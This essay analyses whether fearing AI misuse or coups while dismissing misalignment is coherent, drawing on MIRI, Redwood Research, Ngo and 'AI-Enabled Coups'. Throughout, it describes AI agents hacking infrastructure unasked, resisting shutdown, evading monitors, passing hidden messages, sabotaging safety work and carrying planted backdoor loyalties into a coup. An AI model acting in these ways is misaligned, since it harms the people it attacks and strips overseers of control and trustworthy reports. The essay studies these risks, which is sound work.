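# Whether it is coherent to accept some AI risks while rejecting others

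## The risks in question and the people who accept only some of them

Artificial intelligence could do great harm in several ways that have little in common. A terrorist could misuse an AI system to design a virus. A government could concentrate power by using one to watch and control its people. An AI system could also be misaligned and act, without being told to, against the wishes of its developers and users. Some researchers expect that a capable enough system acting like this would take control of the world from humanity or wipe humanity out. Many people hold the selective view, which accepts misuse of AI or concentration of power as a serious risk but rejects catastrophic misalignment. Pessimists about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, call this view incoherent.

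The dispute intensified on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned, saying that Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026) recounts both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and responds with the selective view. He worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

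### Misuse, concentration of power and misalignment

Misuse is harm done by a person who deliberately directs an AI system to cause it. Very few people have both the wish to kill a great many people and the skill to do it, and the worry is that AI could supply the skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Transformer points out that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack, so the case for even this risk, which nearly everyone accepts, rests partly on extrapolation.

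Concentration of power means a person, company or state using AI to gain control over people who cannot then undo it. The closest real case is China's use of Anthropic's AI to surveil the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. Anthropic disclosed this use, and GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* reports it. The case doesn't fully meet the definition, because nothing in the report suggests that the AI made the state's control permanent. It is also misuse, because somebody directed the system to do the harm. The two risks differ when the person gaining control owns the AI system or writes the law, because that person doesn't have to get around anyone else's safeguards.

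Misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends that neither its developers nor its users intended. Most of the present concern is about agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without approval of each step. Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that many programmers now spend their time supervising agents that write the code, and that these agents can create subagents to help them. He also describes what has become the standard example of misalignment. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked out how to communicate and coordinate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They hacked some of OpenAI's own infrastructure and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and tools, and OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

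That attack counts as misalignment because no one at OpenAI and no customer asked for it. The definition doesn't require consciousness or malice. A system "pursues an end", in the sense needed here, if it picks steps to bring about some outcome and tries others when those fail.

In an ordinary malfunction, by contrast, the system fails at what it was trying to do. In his Noahpinion post *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics blogger Noah Smith observes that more or less every tractor and harvester in the developed world runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of that software fairly soon. His scenario, in which the tractors stop, could involve either kind of failure. It is a malfunction if the cause is a bug that no living programmer can fix, and misalignment if an AI system pushes out malicious updates to stop them without being told to. People starve in both cases. The difference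 is that a more capable system writes fewer bugs but, if it has the wrong aim, gets further towards it.

An engineering mistake can cause misalignment, so a single incident can be an example of both. For instance, an engineer who accidentally rewards cheating during training may produce a system that cheats skilfully and on purpose.

### Obedient machines and superintelligent ones

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person in charge of it wants, whether or not that is good. Catastrophic misuse can therefore happen without misalignment. In Noahpinion's *Here's how we're all going to die*, Smith imagines a 16-year-old in 2029, miserable after a rejection, who asks a jailbroken model (one with its safeguards removed) for viruses that would destroy the human race. The model designs them and finds a laboratory willing to ship them, and civilisation collapses within months.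 Smith calls this model "well-aligned" because it does only what the boy tells it to do.

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the concept of misalignment is itself incoherent. It objects that people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it ignores an instruction not to hack a website, and that there is no single human will for a model to align with. This is a fair criticism of loose usage, but it mostly doesn't apply to the definitions above. A model that builds a weapon on request is a case of misuse, and intent alignment means alignment with whoever is in charge, so it doesn't require humanity to agree on anything. It can be unclear who is in charge when a developer forbids what a user demands, but a system that does what neither of them wants is misaligned either way.

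AI takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity or destroy it. People who fear it usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term has no precise boundary, and the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate upwards. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies that imprecise words still apply to clear cases. Alexander's example is "bigger", which is ambiguous between a tall thin man and a short fat one, though a cruise ship is bigger than either. That seems enough to justify using the term "superintelligence". In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build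 it and says that nobody knows how.

### How official classifications sort the risks

Official classifications separate these risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places biological weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use. Loss of control, the panel's term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, is classed as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability.

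Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a finer division, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause, while misalignment is harm that it knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Neither scheme gives concentration of power its own category, which may be one reason why people who worry about it classify it so differently.

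In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers rated 24 AI risks separately. They gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, according to Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the figures assume efforts to reduce the risks.

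Such lists sort dangers by cause, which helps in deciding who should do what about each, but they don't show whether the dangers rise and fall together. Hospitals, for example, treat lung cancer and heart disease in different wards, even though smoking raises the odds of both.

### Who accepts what

Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September 2026. Pinker declined and instead published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), in which he stands by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". According to a summary of the letter by the Chinese news site ITHome, the risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without enough constraint.

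*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, warned on X in October 2023 that a few companies would control AI if campaigns against its dangers succeeded. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as putting the risk of doom well below that of nuclear war. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023.

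| Who | Date | Accepts | Rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinker | September 2026 | Bioterrorism, cyberattacks, agents without enough constraint | Most "doomer scenarios", as preposterous |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Misuse and systemic harms | Catastrophic misalignment, as the most speculative risk they discuss |
| Smith, in Noahpinion and Noahpinion | 2026 | AI bioterrorism, with about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation | Takeover by robots, for the near future |
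| LeCun | 2023 and 2026 | A few companies controlling AI | Doom, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Andreessen | June 2023 | Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments using AI; Chinese dominance in AI | AI deciding to kill humanity, "a profound category error" |
| Two essayists in Breakthrough Journal | November 2026 | Harmful use by governments, non-state actors and criminals | Misalignment, as an incoherent concept |

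The views in the right-hand column differ more than they appear to. Smith places takeover further in the future more than he rules it out. He calls the scenario "worth worrying about" and wants some people working on defences, but thinks AI will need humans to do physical work for years yet. He has also long expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually, and mostly hopes that it will be kind. Arguing that he has overlooked the power of future AI would therefore do little to counter his view.

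Pinker's left-hand entry is also odd because it may already be misalignment on a small scale, since an agent that does damage because nothing constrained it has not necessarily been following anyone's orders. Others also grant that AI systems will sometimes do what nobody wanted, but deny that it will ever get very bad. Newport takes the Hugging Face attack as a fair sample of the harm to come and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". GZERO Media allows for a smaller version of the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips sacrifices everything else to making more of them. A pessimist can't refute this position just by pointing to one more misbehaving agent.

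The size of the harm matters for misuse too. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. GZERO Media expects bad actors with AI to cause panic and even deaths, but not the end of civilisation, so it concedes rather little about how powerful AI will become. Smith concedes a lot with his 10%. Any argument that starts from "you already accept misuse" will therefore be much stronger against him than against someone who is thinking of fraud and hacked websites.

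### The charge of incoherence

Alexander is one example of a pessimist. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that his published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from one in five to one in three. Pessimists argue that it makes no sense to fear people who use AI but dismiss the danger from AI itself, as the selective view does. In their view, anyone who fears that AI will let a terrorist kill millions or let a ruler permanently subdue a country has already granted that AI systems will be powerful enough to do such things. Humanity would then be safe from the systems themselves only if they followed instructions, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

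The charge of incoherence may mean three things, and each calls for different evidence. It may mean that the claims a person accepts contradict the ones they reject, as when someone holds that AI could design a plague for a terrorist and also that no AI system will ever be able to design one.

Calling the position incoherent may mean that it is improbable on the person's own assumptions. The beliefs don't contradict each other, but if the person estimated the probabilities that powerful AI is built, that it disobeys, and that nobody manages to stop it, then multiplied them, the result would be well above the probability they give for catastrophe from misalignment.

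Accepting only some AI risks may also mean judging them by a double standard. A person might dismiss AI takeover because nothing like it has ever happened, yet fear an AI-designed pandemic, which has never happened either. Smith lists "No one has done this yet" among the bad reasons for staying calm about bioterrorism, and someone who agrees with him can't consistently use that reason to stay calm about takeover.

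## The argument from misuse to misalignment

Put in order, the pessimists' argument against someone who fears misuse but not misalignment runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will be able to cause a catastrophe, or to enable a person to cause one.
2. The safeguards against this can fail.
3. Some developers will be careless.
4. A system that is able to do the harm on request is also able to do it unasked.
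5. Therefore catastrophic misalignment deserves serious weight.

Anyone who worries about misuse already accepts premises 1 and 2. The miserable 16-year-old in Noah Smith's scenario can do harm only if a model can design viruses and he can get around its safeguards.

The misuse argument mostly includes premise 3 too, although developers can be careless in more than one way. A company might vet its customers thoroughly but pay little attention to what goals its training is giving the model. But both kinds of carelessness have the same causes, mainly hurry and money. Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, cites fossil fuel companies and thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, as evidence that firms will put other people at risk for profit. He adds that when the risks are this uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will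 find a good enough solution.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He objects to calling the resulting disaster an "accident", which makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, or "misuse", which suggests a supervillain. Someone who expects companies to cut corners in keeping terrorists away from their systems has no good reason to expect them to be thorough in the rest of their safety work.

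The new premise, number 4, holds only for a system that can carry out the harm itself. It sounds trivial because being able to do something doesn't depend on having been asked, but premise 1 also covers systems that merely enable a catastrophe. For example, a model that can only tell a terrorist how to grow a virus can't grow one on its own.

### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo argues that this gap closes as AI systems become agents. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on his research at OpenAI and meant as a provocation, he proposes that people stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment.

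Ngo argues that a person who misuses a tool is involved at every step, whereas misusing an agent means telling it to do something autonomously. The agent then plans, acts and gets around obstacles in much the same way whether a person gave it the goal or it acquired the goal some other way. He concludes that misuse and misalignment look identical in many respects "except for the very first bit", and he doubts that this difference is the right basis for classifying threats.

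He also thinks that the distinction is of little use to engineers, because anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse will do much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. His most convincing example concerns hidden triggers. A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker plants in a model to make it behave completely differently on certain inputs. A deceptively aligned model behaves well until some situation makes it switch to another policy. In both cases, a tester is looking for unknown inputs that radically change the model's behavior, so a method that finds backdoors should also help to find deception.

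Ngo likens jailbreaking to steganography, in which AI systems pass hidden messages to one another. In both cases a model receives an input that gets it to do something bad, and only the sender differs. The comparison is fair for the receiving model, but it leaves out the concealment that makes steganography hard to catch. A jailbreak can be plainly visible in a chat log.

Monitoring is his weakest example. He is right that much of the same infrastructure can monitor both users and models. But a company worried about misuse can also train the model to refuse bad requests, because it suspects the user and trusts the model. If it suspects the model, those refusals offer little protection, and a copy of the model can't be trusted to review the logs. Checking customers' identities does nothing about a system that acts without a customer.

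Defences against misuse and misalignment therefore partly overlap, but this overlap doesn't affect how likely misalignment is. Similarly, sprinklers can put out both arson and electrical fires, but an insurer can't judge the condition of a building's wiring from the number of local arsonists.

Ngo thinks that, for governments, which actors are involved matters more than whether a human or an AI system started the trouble. The worst bioweapons probably come from militaries, although people usually treat bioweapons as a problem of terrorists using openly released models. Militaries will have capable AI whether or not models are openly released, so someone worried about states might want more open models, to help with defence. Misalignment also varies with the actors involved. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a company has deployed to a million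 people, or one that runs throughout a major military.

He therefore proposes the category of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would count. He says that people trying to stop such a coalition usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

Katja Grace described something similar years earlier in her AI Impacts post *Misalignment and misuse* (2020). She imagines AI systems that plan business strategy. They are profitable for the companies that adopt them, but in the long run they accumulate resources and influence for ends of their own. At the end of the post, a man called Bob gets a great business, the AI gets the future, and the rest of the world loses. That outcome requires Bob to misuse the AI and the AI to be misaligned, and Grace regards it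 as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. Her story illustrates well how the two risks can combine, but it doesn't help to derive misalignment from misuse, because she stipulates that the AI systems have ends of their own, which is what someone with the selective view denies.

### An attack on a network, with an adviser and with an agent

An AI system can make a person more dangerous without being able to cause the same harm on its own. Suppose a criminal wants to attack a software company's network and has an AI adviser that can only answer questions. He chooses the company, asks the system to explain whatever he doesn't understand, and carries out the attack himself. The system helps him, but if he stops, so does the attack. If the adviser were misaligned, it could at most give people bad advice or talk them into something.

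In the next case, the criminal has an agent. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a system that autonomously does tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, "in the way a smart employee would". It has no body, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and it can give directions to humans. With a system like that, the criminal names the company, says what he wants and leaves the system to do the work.

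In the final case, there is no criminal. A respectable firm owns the same agent and asks it to score as high as possible on a test of its skills. The agent works out that the software company's network holds something that would help, and breaks in to get it. Nobody told it to, and the firm would have forbidden it if anyone there had thought of it. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they hacked Hugging Face.

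| | Criminal with an adviser | Criminal with an agent | Agent acting unasked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides to attack | Criminal | Criminal | Agent |
| Who finds a way in | Criminal, with the adviser's help | Agent | Agent |
| Who breaks in and does the damage | Criminal | Agent | Agent |
| Who deals with setbacks | Criminal, by asking again | Agent | Agent |
| Who can call it off | Criminal | Criminal | The agent's owner, if it notices |

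In the middle rows, the agent does the same things whether or not a criminal sent it. It needs the same skills and much the same access, and the software company can stop both attacks by fixing the same weakness. Anyone who fears the criminal's agent has therefore conceded that an agent could carry out the attack without being asked. Ngo's picture is largely right about agents but doesn't fit advisers.

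But the two attacks also differ in how they can end, which he doesn't discuss. A criminal who wants a ransom needs the company to survive long enough to pay it. He can also lose his nerve or be arrested. When an agent acts unasked, there is nobody behind it to deter. However, the agent has to get past its owner's monitoring as well as the victim's defences, while a criminal who runs a model on his own machine can do without the monitoring.

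In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argues that the danger lies in agents and proposes building non-agentic AI first. If only such systems existed, people could still misuse their advice in plenty of ways, but there would be rather little to fear from misalignment. It would then make good sense to worry about misuse and not misalignment, though that view is harder to hold for someone who expects companies to keep selling agents.

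### The missing premise

Premises 1 to 4 show at most that an AI system could do terrible harm unasked, not that any system would. A locksmith is able to burgle houses, but people who give a locksmith their keys aren't usually being reckless. The argument lacks a premise about propensity, meaning how likely a system is to do a harmful thing that it is able to do and that nobody told it to do.

In misuse, human malice fills this gap. Someone who accepts misuse as a serious risk has therefore accepted a fact about people, and that fact doesn't imply anything about what a system does when no malicious person is involved. Answering this objection requires a premise from outside the argument from misuse.

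A pessimist might reply that everyone knows why most locksmiths don't steal (they have consciences and don't want criminal records), while nobody knows anything comparable about AI. That may be true, but not knowing whether a system has a tendency is not evidence that it has one. Whether ignorance supports the pessimist's case depends on what "serious weight" means in the conclusion. Bengio thinks that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before dismissing the risk, and on that standard it is enough that nobody can rule out a harmful propensity. To show that the probabilities aren't tiny, he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. If "serious weight" instead means that misalignment is about as probable as misuse, ignorance is far from enough, and someone has to estimate the probabilities.

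Bengio also offers an argument that doesn't need the missing premise. AI systems could acquire dangerous goals in many ways, he writes, "the simplest being that a human provides them". He has in mind a small minority who would welcome AI overlords, perhaps because they value intelligence above humanity, and who might give a system the goal of preserving itself. Such a system would resist shutdown, and it could plausibly ensure that nobody ever shuts it down by controlling people or getting rid of them.

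If someone deliberately directs an AI system to take control, that is strictly speaking misuse, but it ends with machines in charge. A person who fears that one unhappy teenager might ask for a plague can hardly insist that nobody would ever ask for this. Defenders of the selective view therefore can't dismiss rule by machines by arguing only that AI systems have no ambitions of their own. They have to argue that very few people would want such a thing, or that it is much harder to bring about than an epidemic.

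Bengio connects the two risks again when he discusses the hope that good people's AI systems will outnumber and defeat bad people's. He doubts that an owner's goodwill guarantees that an AI system behaves well, and he thinks the attacker may have the advantage, particularly with bioweapons. He thinks armies have seldom used them mainly because a pathogen can also infect the side that releases it, which wouldn't be a problem for an AI system intent on eliminating humanity. Someone who accepts that AI could make plagues easier to produce has thus accepted that there is a weapon that would suit a hostile AI system better than it suits most people, though this doesn't explain why an AI system would be hostile.

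The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. He says many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk altogether because they find rogue AI implausible. If he is right, a person could hold the selective view and still be as worried about AI as any pessimist.

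Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mostly decline to argue from misuse to misalignment. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they grant that bioterrorism is a real issue but say that responding to it doesn't address superintelligence, because the solutions are quite different, with only some overlap. They don't want to lead people gradually from familiar risks to unfamiliar ones, because there may be too little time and because they think listeners can tell when a speaker is pressing a point he considers secondary. Soares recalls dinners at which people concerned about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was far more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out.

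They come closest to the inference when they discuss who should build superintelligence. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* answers that it makes no difference whether the "good guys" or the "bad guys" get there first, because modern techniques don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. *Aligned to whom?* adds that someone who creates a superintelligence doesn't "have" it, so a terrorist who built one would die with everybody else. This reasoning rests entirely on the claim that nobody can yet put a chosen goal into an AI system. That claim doesn't depend on whether terrorists exist, so this isn't an argument from misuse.

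### Why a capable system might do harm unasked

A theoretical case for propensity has to show that a capable system would pursue goals, that nobody would have intended those goals, and that pursuing them would hurt people. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to show all three. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a non-profit whose research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

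MIRI first argues that a system can finish a long, difficult project in a world that keeps upsetting plans only if it is good at anticipating obstacles and keeps going when it meets them. MIRI's example is the top chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans at once when an opponent blocks them, never goes easy on anyone, and keeps steering the game towards a win. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general claim that building AI systems able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those systems "want" things, in the sense of reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes.

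If so, ability brings some propensity with it, and people who fear the misuse of agents have already accepted part of the reasoning, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is no use to a criminal. But Stockfish also supports the other side. It is relentless about winning, yet it only makes legal moves and doesn't try to get more processors or stop anyone from closing the program. A system can evidently be persistent within a task without having aims beyond it. MIRI could answer that Stockfish leaves the computer alone because it has no information about computers, while a general system would have a great deal. That seems fair, but whether persistence extends beyond the task as a system's knowledge grows is an empirical question that chess programs can't settle.

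Developers don't write the goals of a modern AI system. They run a training process that rewards certain outputs and keeps whatever internal machinery scores well. Machinery that aims at what the developers want will score well, but so will machinery that aims at something else that led to the same outputs during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a reliable guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, a system that developers reward for passing tests might come to aim at passing by any means, and nobody would notice until it found a way to cheat.

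In one of Bengio's examples, developers successfully convey their goal to an AI system but fail to limit how it pursues that goal. They describe, presumably in ordinary language, what the system must not do. This works if the system can easily reach the goal within those limits. Otherwise, it will tend to search for an interpretation of the limits that allows it to reach the goal, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to raise profits while respecting the letter of the law.

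An odd goal that seems harmless can still give an AI system reason to act against people. MIRI gives the example of a system that aims only to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way would be an obstacle to it, just as a wall would. The system would also have reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down or changing its goal, since either would leave the ball at the bottom. Money, computers and influence would help it move the ball, as they would help with nearly any other goal. Systems with very different goals would therefore tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, and a powerful system that pursued them would come into conflict with people. Bengio adds the case of a system that takes control of its own reward mechanism and then has a reason to stop anyone from taking it back.

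*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes the part about training. It argues that people do care about something like passing on their genes, so what evolution selected for may have carried over into human goals better than the example of junk food suggests. It also says that current models follow instructions well in situations far from their training. When its author tried to confuse Claude with ethical dilemmas, the answers were remarkably like those of a trustworthy human.

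That evidence is anecdotal, and it wouldn't persuade MIRI, which holds that a system can act docile when that is convenient without being docile. This reply is logically sound. But if pessimists expect today's systems to behave well whether or not those systems have the right goals, then good behaviour can't refute their view, and they also have less evidence for it. Unless models are already misbehaving, the case for a harmful propensity depends heavily on analogies with evolution and chess.

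### How the risk grows with capability

Even someone who thinks the propensity is small has reason to ask what happens as systems improve. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their aims. Its *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes several mechanisms that people tend to conflate.

Part of the increase comes from propensity, since more capable systems are more likely to be "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. This is because they can do more of their reasoning in a form that nobody can read, so developers are less likely to notice bad aims and train them out. Redwood also expects more of their ability to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which developers reward a system for results, and thinks this makes misalignment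 more likely.

AI systems' opportunity to cause harm grows as well. Developers and users now limit what most systems can access, and they check the output where mistakes would be serious. Redwood expects companies to let powerful systems run autonomously on a massive scale, simply because doing so will be so productive.

A more capable system can also do more with the opportunities it has. It might quietly sabotage computer security or safety research while doing the job its company gave it. With more ability, it might escape the company's control. Taking over the world after that would be even harder, because the system would have to out-compete humanity.

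The selective view disputes only what Redwood says about propensity. People who fear misuse already expect AI systems to become more able, and those who have agents in mind also expect them to have plenty of access. Greater ability and access both multiply the risk from whatever propensity there is. If an agent does something disastrous unasked once in ten million tasks, a company that runs a thousand tasks a day would wait about 27 years for the disaster, and one that runs ten million a day would wait about a day. This arithmetic suits isolated disasters better than takeover, because a system that takes over has to keep up a deception for a long time, and one that goes wrong once in ten million tasks isn't doing that.

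Redwood gives rough figures for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. It rates AI that speeds up AI research threefold as about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure is 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AI that is just able to do all of the research without useful human help. Redwood calls these guesses very uncertain. But they rise a hundredfold from the weakest of these systems to the strongest, so a person could accept them all and still think that misalignment in much weaker systems is hardly worth worrying about.

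Redwood also expects that egregious misalignment will probably become plausible, meaning more than 5% likely, well before the overall risk reaches a 3% chance of takeover. It is less confident of this if models keep reasoning in text that people can read. If Redwood is right, there may be a period when some systems have bad aims but cannot do much to pursue them. A pessimist and someone with the selective view could both see a good deal of misbehaviour and no catastrophe in that period, and each feel vindicated.

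## The argument from concentration of power to misalignment

Someone who fears that a small group will use AI to seize a country may be assuming more about what AI will be able to do than someone who fears that terrorists will use it. Terrorists need help with a single crime, while a group seizing a country needs soldiers to take the capital, officials to govern from it and engineers to keep the electricity on, any of whom can refuse. If AI is going to make seizing a country much easier than it is today, AI systems will have to do much of the work these people do.

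Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this dependence on other people limits even dictators, and that advanced AI would end that dependence. By advanced AI they mean systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

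They compare this danger with AI takeover step by step. In both cases, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. The middle step differs, because in a takeover the AI is misaligned and wants power, whereas in a coup a small group controls it.

### Market power, surveillance and the seizure of a state

The comparison works only for extreme concentration of power. A company can become very powerful with AI that isn't capable enough to run a village or overthrow a government. For example, if most people ask one company's assistant their questions, that company can influence what they believe, and the assistant only has to be popular.

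| | What the AI has to do | Whose cooperation is still necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market power | Be useful enough that customers depend on it | Customers, staff and regulators |
| Control of information | Answer most people's questions, with a slant | Users, who could switch to another assistant |
| Surveillance | Search messages and recordings for suspects | Police, judges and prison guards |
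| Seizure of a state | Fight, plan, govern and put down resistance | Hardly anyone's, in the extreme case |

Market power, control of information and surveillance are forms of concentration that don't need advanced AI, though living under them could be awful. China's surveillance of the Uyghurs relies on human police because software can identify a suspect but can't arrest him. Someone who fears only these forms of concentration hasn't conceded that any AI system could defeat an army, so the pessimists' argument gives them little reason to accept the risk of misalignment.

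A modest form can lead to the extreme one, since a company might spend its profits on building far more capable systems. But someone who expects this has added a prediction about technology to their worry about monopoly, and the argument applies to them because of that prediction.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

The simplest mechanism in *AI-Enabled Coups* is a workforce loyal to one person. A general who orders his troops to fire on a crowd runs the risk that some will refuse, which he wouldn't face with robots built to obey him. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could rush them into adopting these without adequate safeguards. AI systems in government offices could take over censorship, propaganda and the pursuit of political opponents. Strikes would lose their power because the ruler wouldn't need the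 strikers. In time he could replace even the people who helped him take power.

The loyalty may also be hidden, so that a system appears to serve the public while advancing one person's interests. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would design the generation after that and pass the loyalty on. Eventually an army might buy a model that had inherited it. If the company had already replaced most of its researchers with AI, few people would be left to notice.

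The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the best models. Only a few organisations can build these models now, and rising costs or a government takeover of the industry could reduce the number. An executive or official might then keep the most capable model to himself, perhaps on grounds of security. Once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, a leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leader could use millions of copies of its AI to design weapons, with no human employees to blow the whistle, or to hack into the army's existing robots.

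Davidson and colleagues combine all this in a short story set in 2030. The US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of its new central AI project, and he gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The systems pass security tests, and the military deploys them in drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

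### Whether the workforce could seize power for itself

Pessimists infer that if these systems can take the White House for Reeves, they can take it for themselves. The inference from misuse had a gap at this step, because a terrorist may need only an adviser, and an adviser can't carry out an attack. But Reeves needs systems that act in place of people, and they could do so whether or not he had given the order.

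Reeves has also got rid of the people who might have stopped them. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant points out that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI and can't easily have humans control it, because most humans oppose the coup. This would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. An honest company can at least ask its employees to monitor its agents.

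Reeves also has no good way of checking whom his systems serve. They wrote the hidden loyalty into their successors, and he has replaced the researchers who could have inspected the result. If the systems were loyal to something else, he would see the same robots surrounding the same building. Participants in the discussion also raise the possibility that AI systems keep the leader in place for a while because he is convenient for international politics, and he believes he is in charge. They aren't sure whether to count this as a human takeover or an AI takeover. If the systems are bound to end up in control, it seems better to call it an AI takeover with a figurehead.

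However, a human plotter can have an official position, which an AI system lacks. The government gave Reeves his position, and the army accepted his drones because they came from an official project. A misaligned system with the same skills but no official position would have to get its weapons by deception or theft. This difference matters most at the beginning, because once robots make up most of the army, whoever controls them no longer needs an official position.

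A plotter may also need much less AI than Reeves had. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A president might therefore use AI for planning and propaganda, add some drones, and rely on human loyalists for the rest. Someone can fear this without believing that AI could hold a country by itself. If the AI systems turned on the president, they would still have to overcome his armed loyalists.

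Misaligned systems would also have difficulty acting together. A commander can give ten thousand drones a common purpose by issuing an order. Without an order, the drones would have to arrive at one some other way, which is easier if they are all copies of one model with the same flaw than if the army bought them from several companies. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several companies to prevent coups, and this would probably help against AI takeover too.

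So the inference is weak for a coup that AI merely assists, but strong for one in which AI replaces nearly everyone. A person who fears the second kind has accepted that AI systems will have both the ability and the opportunity to take over. Their only remaining argument against misalignment risk is that the systems will lack the propensity to do so, since they can no longer argue that AI will be too weak or that people will always be there to switch it off.

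### Planted loyalties and accidental goals

A hidden loyalty is a goal that testers don't know about. Pessimists argue that if a company could fail to find a goal that an executive planted in a model, it could also fail to find one that arose by accident in training. Ngo similarly observes that detecting backdoors and detecting deception pose much the same problem for testers.

The obvious objection is that a planted goal, unlike an accidental one, has a designer who can help hide it. The designer can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, train the model until the loyalty never shows at the wrong moment, and run the company's own tests on it before anyone else does. If he is the chief executive, he may also be able to interfere with the tests. An accidental goal might cause clumsy misbehavior early, while the system is still too weak to do much damage, and the developers could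 then try to train it out.

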